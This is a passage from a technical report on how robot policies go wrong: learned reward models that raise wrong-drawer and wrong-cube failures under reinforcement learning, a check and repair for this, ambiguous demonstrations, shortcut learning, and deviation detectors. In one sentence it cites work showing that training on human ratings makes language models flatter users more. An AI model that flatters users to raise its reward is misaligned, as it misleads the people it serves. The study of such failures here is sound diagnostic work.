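After training, successes and wrong-drawer failures both became more common, reaching about 27% and 25% of attempts, while other failures became less common. Luo and colleagues found the same pattern with a second starting policy when they compared each test attempt before and after Robometer training. Of the other failures, 302 had become successes and 189 had become wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes had become wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures had become successes.

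Stopping training early does not avoid the problem, because failures involving the wrong drawer increase from the start. With that second policy, wrong-object failures were up by 0.7 points after a quarter of the training, 2.0 after half and 3.8 at the end, while success was up by 1.1, 3.1 and 8.4 points at the same stages.

Under strong optimisation, the highest scores matter more than the averages. If most of the top scores go to wrong-object failures, those failures eventually displace successes too. This happened when Luo and colleagues froze the policy and trained only a small selector, which chose which of 24 fixed noise sequences to feed into it. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4, a drop that an engineer would at least notice.

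The tilt is an idealisation whose accuracy depends on how the robot learns. It is nearly exact for the selectors. Across 26 combinations of task, reward and training run, the predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of .89. When PPO adjusts the whole policy, the robot can also learn movements it never made before, which no reweighting of old rollouts can predict. The tilt predicts the direction of a change better than its size. For the Robometer runs in the drawer task, Luo and colleagues used the individual scores and set $\beta$ to match the gain in reward. They predicted 9.7 points more success and 7.2 points more wrong-object failures, and measured 10.0 and 10.2 across eight runs. For another reward, the tilt predicted 28 points more success, but the robot gained 16.

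### Why an accurate reward model can still mislead

Before training against a reward model, engineers usually check that it separates successes from failures. A common measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives .5 and perfect separation gives 1. Robometer's AUROC on the starting policy's attempts in the drawer task was .850, which seems fairly good.

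That figure is an average over two kinds of failure. Of the 424 failures, 72, or 17%, were wrong-object failures. Robometer told successes from these with an AUROC of only .539, barely better than guessing. It told successes from the other 352 failures with an AUROC of .914. Weighted by their numbers, the two make up the total:

$$0.17\times 0.539+0.83\times 0.914\approx 0.850$$

If Robometer had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success, the first term would be zero but the total would still be about .76. If it had ranked them all correctly, the total would be about .93. The easy failures largely determine the result because there are so many of them.

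A better ranking might not solve the problem either. Suppose successes scored .90, wrong-object failures .60 and other failures .10. The reward model would separate successes from all failures perfectly, but wrong-object failures would score far above average, so weak optimisation would still make them more common.

Luo and colleagues also gave Robometer the same videos with different instructions to find out what it had failed to learn. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, every group of attempts scored close to zero, so the model does respond to the kind of task. When the instruction was to open the *top* drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged .75 and those that had opened the top one .60. RoboReward-8B made the same mistake by a smaller margin, 4.91 against 4.83 on its five-point scale, even though its scoring rules call for a 1 when the robot handles the wrong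 object.

This makes it harder to infer from the robot's behaviour how its task was stated. The instruction "Open the middle drawer" is clear to a person, but the robot learned from scores that hardly depended on which drawer was named, rather than from the instruction directly. Those scores are as much a part of the task specification as the instruction is.

### Predictions made before training

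An explanation is more convincing if it predicts new results than if it only fits existing ones. Luo and colleagues therefore wrote down predictions for a second task, in which the robot has to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block with a decoy cube nearby.

The starting policy had learned from demonstrations that stacked the decoy half the time, and it chose a cube mainly by position, so swapping the two cubes largely swapped which one it stacked. A robot that stops stacking from one position will mostly start stacking from the other, so the score for a wrong stack should be compared with the score for a correct stack, not with the scores for attempts that stack nothing. With a decoy that was almost the same red as the target, Robometer's mean scores were as follows.

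| Cube stacked | From the first position | From the second position |
|---|---|---|
| Red target | .55 | .73 |
| Near-red decoy | .52 | .67 |

Robometer's scores were higher when the robot stacked the cube from the second position, whichever cube that was. With the target in the first position and the decoy in the second, a wrong stack scored .67 and a correct one .55, so Luo and colleagues predicted that training on these scores would increase wrong stacks. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts, while training on true success eliminated them. With the cubes swapped, a correct stack scored .73 and a wrong one .52, so they predicted no increase in wrong stacks, which fell from 18% to zero.

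In a third arrangement, the target was back in the first position, but the decoy was blue in some training attempts and near-red in others. Robometer gave stacks of the blue cube very low scores, 0.12 or 0.17 depending on position. Since the policy chooses a position the same way for both decoys, Luo and colleagues predicted that training with the blue decoy would make it prefer the target's position in both cases. Wrong stacks again fell from 18% to zero.

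These results are strong because the same reward model made the robot much worse in one arrangement and much better in the other two, as predicted. But the predictions depend on choosing the right comparison. In the swapped arrangement, wrong stacks scored .52 and the average attempt .34, so applying the drawer rule, which compares wrong stacks with all attempts, would have predicted an increase in wrong stacks. In the third arrangement, applying the tilt separately to each decoy would have given the wrong prediction for the near-red one. The rule works if people already know which behaviours the policy trades against each other. They may have to experiment with the policy to find out.

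### A check and a repair

Engineers can use the rule as a check before training. They run the starting policy once, label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score every attempt with the reward model. If the wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with, training will probably make them more common. The check took 120 to 512 attempts in these experiments, a small fraction of a training run, so people could label the videos by hand if no simulator were available.

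The check correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would grow more than under the true signal in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues applied it. They made seven of the predictions before training. The check is also correct on videos from the physical arm, where Robometer's scores averaged 0.59 for the starting policy's wrong-object failures and 0.10 for all of that policy's trials.

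When the check predicts trouble, the reward has to change, but two obvious changes did not work. The first was to subtract the score a video would get under an instruction that names the wrong drawer. Robometer's score depends so little on which drawer is named that the difference ranked wrong-object failures above successes. The second was to give no reward if any other object moved by more than 1 mm. The starting policy had nudged another drawer by at least that much in 85 of its 88 successes, and training on this rule cut successes from 88 to 25 of 512 attempts.

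The repair that worked was to change the video. After each simulated attempt, the program puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, then renders the eight frames again for Robometer to score. A robot that wrongly opened the upper drawer now appears to have opened nothing. In the drawer task, the mean score of wrong-object failures dropped from .61 to .19, below the new overall mean of .27, while successes still scored .61. With these scores and $\beta=0.5$, the tilt gives about 11% wrong-object failures and 32% successes. Real training produced 16% and 31%, about the same as with the true signal. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had done the most harm, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on the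 original scores.

Rendering the frames a second time without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement comes from resetting the objects. The method needs a simulator during training, though the policy can run on a real robot afterward. It removes the reward for moving other objects but does not penalize moving them, so a robot that opens the right drawer and drags another one along still gets full credit despite this side effect. The method can also only remove credit earned with an object that the instruction leaves out. If a reward model gave too high a score to a glass pouring along a container's rim, resetting the other objects would not correct the score, because the container is the object the robot is supposed to use.

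### How far the finding extends

Luo and colleagues state that their work covers two simulated tasks, one to eight training runs per reward, and one task on hardware. They tested RoboReward-8B on only one drawer layout. Unlike the first starting policy, the second had already been trained against both reward models in earlier experiments, so it is not a fresh test.

Training amplified wrong-object failures in only 11 of the 20 runs in the selector experiments, and which decoy led to amplification depended on the reward model. Robometer amplified wrong stacks with the near-red decoy but not the blue one, while LIV, an older model that compares the final image with the instruction, amplified them only with the blue decoy. An engineer therefore can't assume that a decoy is safe because it looks distinctive to a person.

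The two reward models' developers report mixed evidence. Liang and colleagues had already seen RoboReward reinforce wrong-object behaviour when they trained a policy on a real arm, which supports the general finding, but they also report that their policy learned from Robometer to avoid moving the wrong object. The results are compatible if the objects in their scene were, like the blue and red cubes, easier to tell apart than two drawers of one cabinet, but nobody has shown that this was the reason.

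Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues found that more accurate reward models produced more successful robots, with a correlation of .83 across three simulated tasks. They concluded that accuracy on recorded attempts is a good guide to how well training will go. Luo and colleagues' results are consistent with this, because success also rose in their drawer experiments. But the correlation covers only how often a robot succeeds, so it leaves out what the robot does in failed attempts, such as opening the wrong drawer. Two reward models may produce the same success rate even though one robot usually fails by doing nothing and the other by pulling open something else.

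The rule itself has support from outside robotics. Luo and colleagues credit Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) with the same rule for language models, where it explains why training on human ratings can make a model flatter its users more. Flattering answers become more frequent if they score above the model's average answer.

The check can miss a side-behaviour that nobody expects, and better statistics would not fix this. Someone has to choose to count a behaviour, such as opening another drawer, as its own category before anyone can calculate its average score. In a pouring task, people who sorted the starting policy's attempts into full and not full would never calculate a score for pours along the rim. They might catch the behaviour if they first watched the attempts and grouped them by how the robot moved, but only if the starting policy already pours along the rim occasionally.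 If the movement appears only during training, there are no examples of it to score beforehand.

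## Demonstrations that fit more than one task

One movement can serve several purposes, so a demonstration can be ambiguous even though it seems to avoid the faults of written and learned rewards by showing the whole movement, which nobody has to put into a formula. Suppose a person guides a robot arm carrying coffee across a desk and always takes the cup around a laptop instead of over it. Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) point out in *GIFT* that the robot may learn to avoid laptops, although the person wanted to keep liquids away from anything that water would damage. Both goals lead to the same movement in every scene the person demonstrated, but to different movements elsewhere.

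| Scene | Goal: avoid laptops | Goal: keep liquids away from electronics |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee and a laptop (demonstrated) | Detour | Detour |
| Paper notebook and a laptop | Detour | Straight across |
| Coffee and a phone | Straight across | Detour |

A robot that has learned to avoid laptops wastes a little time with the notebook, but it also carries coffee over the phone.

### Many rewards for one behaviour

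*Inverse reinforcement learning* works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. Ng and Russell showed in 2000 that behaviour alone never determines a unique reward. Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the total reward a robot can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ from then on. With finite numbers of states and actions, the policy is optimal exactly when no single change of action would pay:

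$$Q^{\pi}(s,\pi(s)) \;\ge\; Q^{\pi}(s,a)\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a$$

If the reward is zero everywhere, both sides are zero, so every policy is optimal, including the one the person demonstrated. Less trivial rewards can also satisfy the inequalities. Doubling every reward preserves them, and so does adding any of the potential-based bonuses described earlier. Ng and Russell also assumed that the learner knows what the person would do in every state. A few dozen recordings cover far fewer states, so even more rewards fit them.

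Ng and Russell proposed choosing among these rewards by taking the one under which the person's actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin. They also added a preference for small rewards, which does not come from the demonstrations.

A later method, which Amin and colleagues use, assumes that people are more likely to choose a path $\xi$ the more reward it earns, with probability proportional to $e^{R(\xi)}$. A reward of zero would make every path equally likely, so a person who keeps taking the same detour provides evidence against it. The method still can't separate features that always occur together. Let $c_L$ measure how close a path comes to a laptop and $c_E$ how close it comes to any electronic device, with both at zero if there is no such object, and let the reward be

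$$R = -(w_L\,c_L + w_E\,c_E)$$

If the laptop is the only device in every demonstration, then $c_L = c_E$ and the reward reduces to $-(w_L+w_E)\,c_L$. The recordings can determine the sum of the weights but not how it splits. If the sum is 1, $w_L$ and $w_E$ could be 1 and 0, which would let the robot pass over a phone freely, or 0 and 1, which would make it avoid the phone as strictly as the laptop. Every recording has the same probability under both. More recordings with only a laptop would not help distinguish them, but one with a phone on the desk might. This is why some researchers ask people for demonstrations of particular scenes.

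Amin and colleagues describe the coffee example as reward misspecification. In this report's terms, the demonstrations are underspecified, and the learned reward is misspecified only if the algorithm learns the wrong weights.

### How GIFT chooses a goal

GIFT uses a language model, GPT-4o, to choose among the goals that fit the demonstrations. The model receives pairs of movements from the same scenes, one by the person and one by, for example, a shortest-path planner. Each movement is given as a series of measurements, such as the position of the hand and its distance from each object, with a description of what they mean. The model compares the movements to find where the person went out of their way, then writes a short statement of the goal, such as avoiding liquids near water-sensitive electronics.

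The learned reward then stays fixed. When a new object appears, the program uses the language model to check whether, under that goal, the object plays the same part as one from the demonstrations. If it does, the program scores the movement as if the familiar object were in its place. Otherwise it treats the new object as irrelevant. Suppose a person demonstrates packing a paintbrush into a backpack. If the inferred goal is to pack art supplies, modelling clay counts as a paintbrush. If the goal is to set aside painting supplies, the clay is irrelevant but watercolours count.

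Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four tabletop tasks with a simulated arm and more than 50 objects, using test objects kept out of training. They measured how often the reward scored the preferred movement higher in 250 pairs per scene. GIFT did better than programs that matched objects by appearance or by the wording of their descriptions, and than the same language model without an inferred goal. Its lead over the next best method was 20% in packing a backpack and filling a drawer, and 7% in carrying a mug and sweeping away from a spill. The simpler methods tended to group a toothbrush or a broomstick with the paintbrush, and a paper ring with a diamond one. On a physical Franka arm, GIFT correctly favoured packing the clay and storing a valuable phone.

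These tests show that a language model is good at guessing ordinary goals. In the simulations, the researchers wrote the true goals, which were sensible categories such as valuables or reading material. If someone steered everything around a laptop because its screen was loose, but happened to be carrying coffee each time, GIFT would probably infer that they were worried about liquid. The recordings would fit both goals, and the language model would choose the more common one. Amin and colleagues also warn that the inferred goal may be too broad or too narrow, and that GIFT cannot yet abstain when its inference is uncertain.

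### Copying the wrong cause

Behaviour cloning copies actions without inferring a reward, so it has no explicit goal to get wrong. It can still rely on the wrong inputs, because recordings show what the person did but not which part of the scene they were responding to.

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) give the example of a network that learns to drive from recordings that show a dashboard light, which comes on whenever the driver brakes. Drivers keep braking for many frames in a row, so the light predicts braking very well, and the network can learn to brake when the light is on without learning to look for pedestrians. On the road, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the car doesn't stop. A network that cannot see the dashboard has to learn from the road, and it drives better. De Haan and colleagues call this *causal confusion*, because the network treats an effect of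 braking as its cause. They propose training one policy on many hypotheses about which inputs matter, then using a few trial runs or questions to an expert to find the right hypothesis.

A robot's joint readings can mislead its policy in the same way as the brake light. A moving arm will usually keep moving in the same direction for the next fraction of a second. If the arm starts, stops or changes direction at only six of the 300 steps in a recording, a policy that always continues the current motion is right 98% of the time. The training error is an average over all the steps, so mistakes at the six that matter most hardly affect it.

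*What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, an engineering student's account of six weeks spent on a household-robotics challenge, describes this failure. The student's team trained a VLA that predicted recorded actions accurately, even in recordings it had not seen, but when they ran it, the robot mostly jittered in place. The model had learned to continue a motion but not to start one. To fix this, the team hid the joint positions in 60% of the training examples, reducing that share over time, so that the network had to use the camera images. The account includes no controlled comparison, and the final score in the challenge was only 1.78%, so the evidence that the failure occurs is stronger than the evidence that hiding joint positions fixes it.

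### Small errors that grow

Even a policy that responds to the right causes makes small errors, and these can lead it into situations its training data doesn't cover. If a robot tilts the glass slightly too far, its next observation may be one that no demonstrator ever produced. The network has learned from little relevant data there, so its next error is likely to be larger. Roboticists call this *compounding error*.

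A simple model shows how quickly it can grow. Suppose that a policy has probability $\epsilon$ of making a mistake at each decision, and that after one mistake every later decision is wrong too. A mistake at step $t$ of a $T$-step attempt spoils all the remaining steps, so the expected number of wrong decisions is roughly

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon\,(T-t+1)\;\approx\;\frac{\epsilon T^2}{2}$$

as long as $\epsilon T$ is small. If the robot recovered from each mistake at once, the number would be only $\epsilon T$. For a pour of 22 decisions with a 1% error rate, an exact calculation gives 2.4 wrong decisions without recovery and 0.22 with it. Doubling the length of the pour raises the first number to 8.6 and the second to 0.44.

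Real robots fall somewhere between these extremes. The student reports that the robot sometimes backed away after a failed grasp and tried again, although no demonstration included this. The team also found that a policy that replanned at every step succeeded in about 30% of navigation tasks, while one that carried out 50 planned actions before replanning succeeded in all of them. The student attributes this to the policy's lack of memory, which meant that halfway through a doorway it might try to open the door again.

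Compounding error is a failure of skill, so a spill late in a long pour is weak evidence about the quality of the demonstrations. One way to distinguish compounding error from causal confusion is to start the robot from a recorded position shortly before the spill. A policy that had drifted should now pour properly, but a policy that can only continue a motion will fail immediately if it starts from rest.

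### Policies that follow the scene instead of the instruction

Demonstrations can fit more than one task even when the collection is large and varied. Open X-Embodiment, which combines datasets from many sources, has more than a million recordings. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) told three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene. All three consistently performed the motions for picking up a Coke can, a task that comes from a different dataset in the collection than the spoon task.

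Xing and colleagues reproduced the problem on a real robot. They fine-tuned the $\pi_0$ model on demonstrations of one instruction recorded from viewpoint A and demonstrations of another recorded from viewpoint B. When they gave the second instruction from viewpoint A, the robot carried out the first.

They trace this to the way people build such collections. Each dataset covers a few tasks from a few viewpoints, and the datasets have little in common. To measure how strongly a task $u$ is linked to an irrelevant factor $v$, such as the viewpoint, Xing and colleagues use normalised mutual information, which is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if each determines the other. For two equally large datasets that share no tasks or viewpoints, it is

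$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{4}{C+4}$$

where $C$ adds up the entropy, or variety in bits, of the tasks and viewpoints within both datasets. If each dataset has a single task and a single viewpoint, $C=0$ and the link is perfect. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, $C=8$ and the value drops to one third. But the viewpoint still reveals which dataset a recording belongs to, and therefore which four tasks are possible. More variety within each dataset dilutes the shortcut, while removing it requires datasets that share viewpoints. Xing and colleagues report that their controlled experiments support both causes, and that altering existing recordings to add variety made $\pi_0$ rely less on shortcuts.

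LIBERO, the most widely used simulated benchmark for VLAs, can hide these shortcuts, because its test tasks are the training tasks with the objects moved by barely visible amounts. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) made larger changes. They replaced the salad dressing with alphabet soup and told the robot to pick up the dressing, and it grasped the soup. When they removed the dressing without replacing it, the robot closed its gripper on empty air. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the robot picked up the dressing in almost the same way as before.

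Zhou and colleagues present these as examples and do not report how often they occurred. They interpret the response to random letters as evidence that the policy makes little use of language. That may be true, but every demonstration showed a robot carrying out a task, so the policy had no example of waiting for a sensible instruction.

Moving the object gave clearer results. The success rates of OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ dropped to zero when the object was moved more than 0.2 simulator units, and the newer $\pi_{0.5}$ dropped to zero beyond about 0.4. The hand went to where the object had been in training. All three policies scored above 90% on the standard benchmark but close to zero after most changes of position or task, although $\pi_{0.5}$ still succeeded 38% of the time in one group of tasks with changed positions. The policies could put a bowl on a stove or turn the stove on, but failed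 when one instruction combined the two tasks.

Rewording the instruction is a weaker test, because the correct movement stays the same and a policy that ignores the words can pass. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), which changes seven features such as the camera position, the lighting and the wording, suggests that this happens. With reworded instructions, the model OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 99.0% of the tasks in LIBERO's "Object" group but only 53.2% in its "Goal" group. In other groups the scene can reveal the task, but all the Goal tasks use the same objects in the same layout, so the robot needs the instruction to know which one to do.

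Newer policies cope much better with these changes. The table gives success rates on *LIBERO-Plus*.

| Policy | Reworded instructions | All seven kinds of change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.0% | 15.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 79.5% | 69.6% |
| ABot-M0 | 83.9% | 80.0% |
| ΔWAM | 91.2% | 87.8% |

The figures for ABot-M0 come from *RoboSeed* (2026), which tested it on 10,030 variants without further training and cautions that the results do not show that it understands all language variations. ABot-M0 scored 96.8% on the unchanged tasks. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that its own model scored 98.2% on those tasks and beat $\pi_{0.5}$ by only about two points on the changed ones. Since $\pi_{0.5}$ did badly in Zhou and colleagues' tests, a policy's apparent robustness must depend heavily on what the testers change, and perhaps on how they trained it.

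A policy can also carry out the second half of a task when the first half has failed. In *Recursive Harness Distillation Across Agents for Robot Manipulation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a large language model, GPT-6 Astra, experiment with a VLA called GR00T on tasks such as putting a spoon on a towel. Astra then wrote a playbook for a cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which supervises the robot. The playbook includes an entry on cases where GR00T moves to the destination without the object, and a warning that GR00T may close the gripper when told to open it.

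Kim and colleagues do not report how often the robot travelled empty-handed or test why. One possible reason is that in successful demonstrations, the gripper is almost always holding the object once it has closed. The rule "move on when the gripper has closed" therefore fits the recordings as well as "move on when the object is in the gripper", and the two rules lead to different behaviour only after a failed grasp. The playbook's advice is to use a simple grasping instruction and direct GR00T's attention to the object's current location. With the whole playbook, Luna raised the success rate on 48 test cases from 41.7% to 66.7%. Changing the instruction contributed more to this improvement than adjusting the policy's attention or correcting its actions, so GR00T was clearly responding to language, though not always as a person would.

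### What a robot cannot sense

A robot with no sense of weight or touch may be unable to tell a full gripper from an empty one. In their Lund University master's thesis, *Diffusion Policy for Force- and Vision-Guided Robotic Liquid Pouring Task*, Xie and Zhang (2026) studied a similar problem with a two-armed robot. One arm picks up an empty container, and the other picks up a full one and pours from it. The containers held rice, which is safer than liquid but doesn't slosh or splash. A person gave 150 demonstrations with virtual-reality controls, and Xie and Zhang trained three versions of a diffusion policy on them. They tested each version 20 times and counted a pour as a success only if all the rice ended up in the target container.

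| What the robot could sense, besides joint positions | Grasped empty container | Grasped full container | Started pouring | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overhead camera | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Overhead camera and two wrist cameras | 18 | 12 | 11 | 7 |
| Three cameras and joint torque | 19 | 19 | 19 | 9 |

With only the overhead camera, the robot usually failed at the first grasp, probably because it could not judge depth. The wrist cameras largely solved that problem, but the robot often stopped later in the task. Sometimes the second arm never reached for the full container, and sometimes the robot held both containers in position and did not pour.

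Xie and Zhang attribute the second kind of stop to the fact that full and empty containers look almost the same to the cameras. Let $o$ be what the robot observes and $z$ the state of the container, full or empty. The best possible copy of the person's behaviour is then

$$p(a\mid o)=\sum_{z} p(z\mid o)\;p(a\mid o,z)$$

A demonstrator tips a container when it is full and moves it away when it is empty. If both states produce the same observation, the policy can only reproduce each action as often as it occurs in the recordings. More demonstrations would make those frequencies more accurate, but the policy still couldn't match the action to the container's state. A policy can learn to copy a response only if its observations include what the demonstrator was responding to, or something else that gives the same information.

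Joint torque provides such information, because a full container is heavier. With torque, the robot started to pour in 19 trials instead of 11, a difference that would arise less than 1% of the time if torque had no effect. The rise from 7 to 9 complete successes could easily be due to chance. Once the robot had started to pour, it finished a smaller share of attempts with torque (9 of 19) than without it (7 of 11), but these numbers are too small to establish a real decline. The remaining failures with torque typically began when the two containers collided. The collision produced torque readings unlike those in the demonstrations, and the robot responded with unexpected movements. The additional sensor thus helped the robot recognise the stage of the task, but also added a new way for its inputs to differ from the training data.

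In *How Robots Learn to Pour by Seeing and Feeling*, a popular summary of the thesis, Xie and Zhang say they did not expect raw torque readings to be more useful than a calculated weight for the container. The raw readings combine the container's weight with the weight and motion of the arm. They had first tried to calculate the container's changing weight from the robot's own estimate of the force at its hand, which would have given the policy a clear measure of progress, but the estimates were too unreliable. In one test they added 110 g at a time, and the calculation gave between 60 and 99 g, with an average error of about 22%. The arm was carrying about 1.3 kg, and its force estimates become accurate only above roughly 2.1 kg.

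This makes sense if the policy needs to recognise the stage of the task rather than measure weight. For instance, in the arm that held the receiving container, the torque at the last joint peaked when the arm set off, when the pouring began and when the pouring finished. However, Xie and Zhang did not train a policy on the weight estimate or on torque corrected for gravity. They acknowledge that the raw readings may have helped partly by giving the robot more information about its posture.

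### Robots that teach robots

The person who demonstrated the pour knew what the robot was supposed to do, but a robot that learns from another robot may copy its teacher's errors as part of the task. Maessen and colleagues simulated a chain of 30 robots, each teaching the next to use a two-handed saw. The researchers used a formula to set the first robot's stroke at 15 cm.

A handover took 30 seconds. For the first ten, the teacher moved the saw firmly while the learner let its arm follow and recorded the motion. In the next ten, the learner worked out when to hold its arm stiff and pull, and when to yield. In the last ten, the two sawed as partners. The learner recorded where the saw went, which was never exactly where the teacher was trying to move it, and the motion it later taught included this difference.

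Under the standard settings, the stroke grew by roughly 20% at each handover, from 15 to 45 cm in about six handovers. It stopped growing only because the saw was 45 cm long and its handles began to hit the wood. In the chain that Maessen and colleagues describe in detail, peak forces also rose on both robots until about the tenth handover. After that, the learner's force fell relative to the teacher's, perhaps because the saw had begun to tilt.

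The rule for stiffness made matters worse. If the saw was a distance $e$ from where the learner expected it, the learner set its stiffness to

$$K = \left(\frac{|e|}{2\text{ cm}}\right)^{2} K_{\max}$$

up to the maximum $K_{\max}$. An error of 1 cm gave a quarter of the maximum and an error of 2 cm or more gave all of it. As the gap between the expected and actual motion widened along the chain, the robots became stiff for most of the stroke, when they should have been taking turns to pull and yield.

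Maessen and colleagues varied ten factors one at a time and ran five chains for each setting. Four made a visible difference: the maximum stiffness, the time per stroke cycle, the offset between the robots' bases and the friction of the wood. The initial stroke, the distance between the robots, the saw's length and mass, the robot model and the error threshold mattered less. When the robots sawed twice as fast, the stroke stayed the same length but its centre drifted towards the teacher's base. When they sawed more slowly, the teacher overshot and corrected itself, and the learners copied these corrections, so the motion became rougher with each handover. Slower sawing also took about a third as much work per cycle.

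Under the standard settings, the motion drifted by nearly the same amount in all five chains, while the stiffness varied more. The growing stroke was therefore a consistent bias in the copying rather than random noise, so longer demonstrations from the same teacher would probably not have removed it. Maessen and colleagues note that a longer stroke could help with a longer saw or thicker wood, but nobody had asked for it. Each learner's stroke was only a few centimetres longer than its teacher's, so every robot could easily pass a check against the one before it. A comparison with the first robot would show that the stroke had tripled.

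## Detecting deviations from trajectory and force data

A program can measure how far a rollout deviates only after someone has chosen what to compare it with, just as the sawing robots' drift was obvious only in comparison with the first robot.

### Deviation from what?

The easiest way to detect a deviation is to compare a new rollout with the policy's usual behaviour. An engineer records, for example, 50 rollouts, and a program raises an alarm when a new one looks different from them. This works for accidents, such as a glass slipping in the gripper. But it misses a side-behaviour that the policy performs every time, because the recorded rollouts contain it too.

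Suppose a policy has learned to pour along the rim. In its 50 recorded rollouts, the lip of the glass spends an average of 80% of the pouring time near the rim, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. A new rim pour with 82% is only a third of a standard deviation from the average, so the program passes it. If the robot then makes its only correct pour, with 5% of the time near the rim, that rollout is 12.5 standard deviations from the average, so the program flags it as an anomaly.

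Comparing the robot's behaviour with demonstrations gives a different result. If demonstrators spent an average of 3% of the pour near the rim, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the rim pour is almost 40 standard deviations from their mean. But a harmless change of method, such as pushing a can that every demonstrator lifted, can deviate just as much. The Delft robot learned from reward alone, so there were no demonstrations to compare it with.

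A written task condition, such as "at most 5 g outside the container", doesn't depend on the policy's usual behaviour or on demonstrations, but it covers only what somebody thought to write down. A person watching the robot can also object to things nobody wrote down, so their judgement is the closest of these references to the intended task. But people are slow and can disagree. The table applies each reference to four invented cases.

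| Behaviour | Policy's usual behaviour | Demonstrations | Written limit of 5 g spilled | Person watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual rim pour that spills 28 g | Normal | Deviates | Deviates | Objects |
| One proper pour by the same policy | Deviates | Normal | Normal | Approves |
| Habitual clean pour from the left, demonstrated from the right | Normal | Deviates | Normal | Approves |
| Habitual clean pour that scrapes the rim | Normal | Deviates | Normal | Objects |

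Many detectors combine two of these references by comparing a new rollout with the policy's own successful rollouts, which requires a test for success. If that test is a scale reading, a rim pour that reaches the target weight counts as a success, and the detector will treat similar pours as normal.

### Features that separate the pours

The Delft behaviours differ in ways that a program can compute from a log. Suppose the container has a radius of 5 cm, and the log holds the hand's position $x_t$ and rotation $R_t$, the container's centre $c_t$, the force on the scale $F_t$ and the mass of liquid left in the glass $m_t$. The lip of the glass is at a fixed offset $\ell$ from the hand, so its position is

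$$p_t = x_t + R_t\,\ell$$

The program picks out the steps at which the glass is losing liquid and measures the horizontal distance between $p_t$ and $c_t$. From this it gets the mean distance and the share of pouring time that the lip spends within 1 cm of the rim. It also records how far the lip travels around the centre, as an angle. To find shaking, it subtracts the slow drift from the lip's position and looks for the strongest frequency in what remains. It counts a force spike whenever the scale reads at least 0.3 N more than its median over the surrounding second. Finally, it compares what the glass has lost with what the scale has gained:

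$$b_t = (m_0 - m_t) - \frac{F_t - F_0}{g}$$

With $g = 9.81$ m/s², a force of 1 N corresponds to about 102 g. The table gives invented values for one pour of each kind, with the mass balance $b_t$ taken after the glass has moved away.

| Feature | Slow pour | Rim pour | Shaking | Watering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance from centre | 1.5 cm | 4.8 cm | 1.7 cm | 12 cm |
| Pouring time near the rim | 3% | 82% | 5% | 8% |
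| Angle swept around the centre | – | 140° | – | 20° |
| Oscillation | 1 mm, irregular | 3 mm, irregular | 9 mm at 1.6 Hz | 2 mm, irregular |
| Force spikes | 1 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Glass loss minus scale gain | 3 g | 28 g | 9 g | 70 g |

Distance separates watering from the other three, and the rim pour from the slow pour. But a robot that pours half the time over the centre and half 10 cm away has a mean distance of 5 cm, about the same as the rim pour. The share of time near the rim distinguishes the two.

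The angle distinguishes a robot that traces the rim from one that pours over a single spot on it. The angle is uninformative when the lip is close to the centre, because a wobble of a few millimetres can then change it by 180°. The program therefore leaves the angle blank for the slow pour and the shaking.

Only the oscillation clearly separates shaking from a slow pour. The Delft policy sends four commands a second, so the fastest shake it can command is 2 Hz, with the arm reversing direction at every command. A log with four samples a second would barely capture that, and a faster vibration of the arm would falsely appear in it as a slower one. The simulator's 120 steps a second are more than enough.

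Force spikes alone do little to distinguish the rim pour from shaking, since liquid arriving in bursts also produces them. They are more useful when combined with position, because a spike that occurs while the lip is level with the rim and close to it suggests contact.

The mass balance shows a spill but not its cause, and two faults can cancel out. If 25 g lands on the table while the glass presses on the container with 0.25 N, the balance is close to zero. The program should therefore compute the balance throughout the pour and again after the glass has moved away, when only the spill still affects it. A clearly negative balance during the pour means that the scale has registered more than the glass has lost. Liquid that runs down the outside of the container and collects on the scale does not change the balance, so the position features are still needed.

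A simulator can calculate the mass in the glass by counting particles, but a physical robot has to estimate it. Xie and Zhang's weight estimates had an error of 22%, which would come to 33 g on a 150 g pour, more than the rim pour spilled. Weighing the glass before and after the pour would be more accurate but would give no reading during it.

A simple rule is enough to label these four pours. It labels a pour as watering if the mean distance exceeds 8 cm, as a rim pour if the lip spends more than half the time near the rim, as shaking if it oscillates by more than 5 mm at a clear frequency, and as ordinary otherwise. Spill is checked separately, and with a limit of 5 g the slow pour passes and the shaking pour fails. Real rollouts would overlap more than these four, and a single cut-off may not suit every rim pour. The rule also covers only behaviours already seen, and would label a new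 one as ordinary.

### Comparing whole recordings

A program can avoid guessing which features matter by comparing the complete recording with a reference. Speed then gets in the way. If one robot fills the container in 5.5 seconds and another in 7.5, their force traces differ at almost every moment even if they follow the same course. *Dynamic time warping* solves this by stretching one recording to fit the other. For two traces $a$ and $b$, it fills in a table of costs,

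$$D(i,j)=|a_i-b_j|+\min\{D(i-1,j),\;D(i,j-1),\;D(i-1,j-1)\},$$

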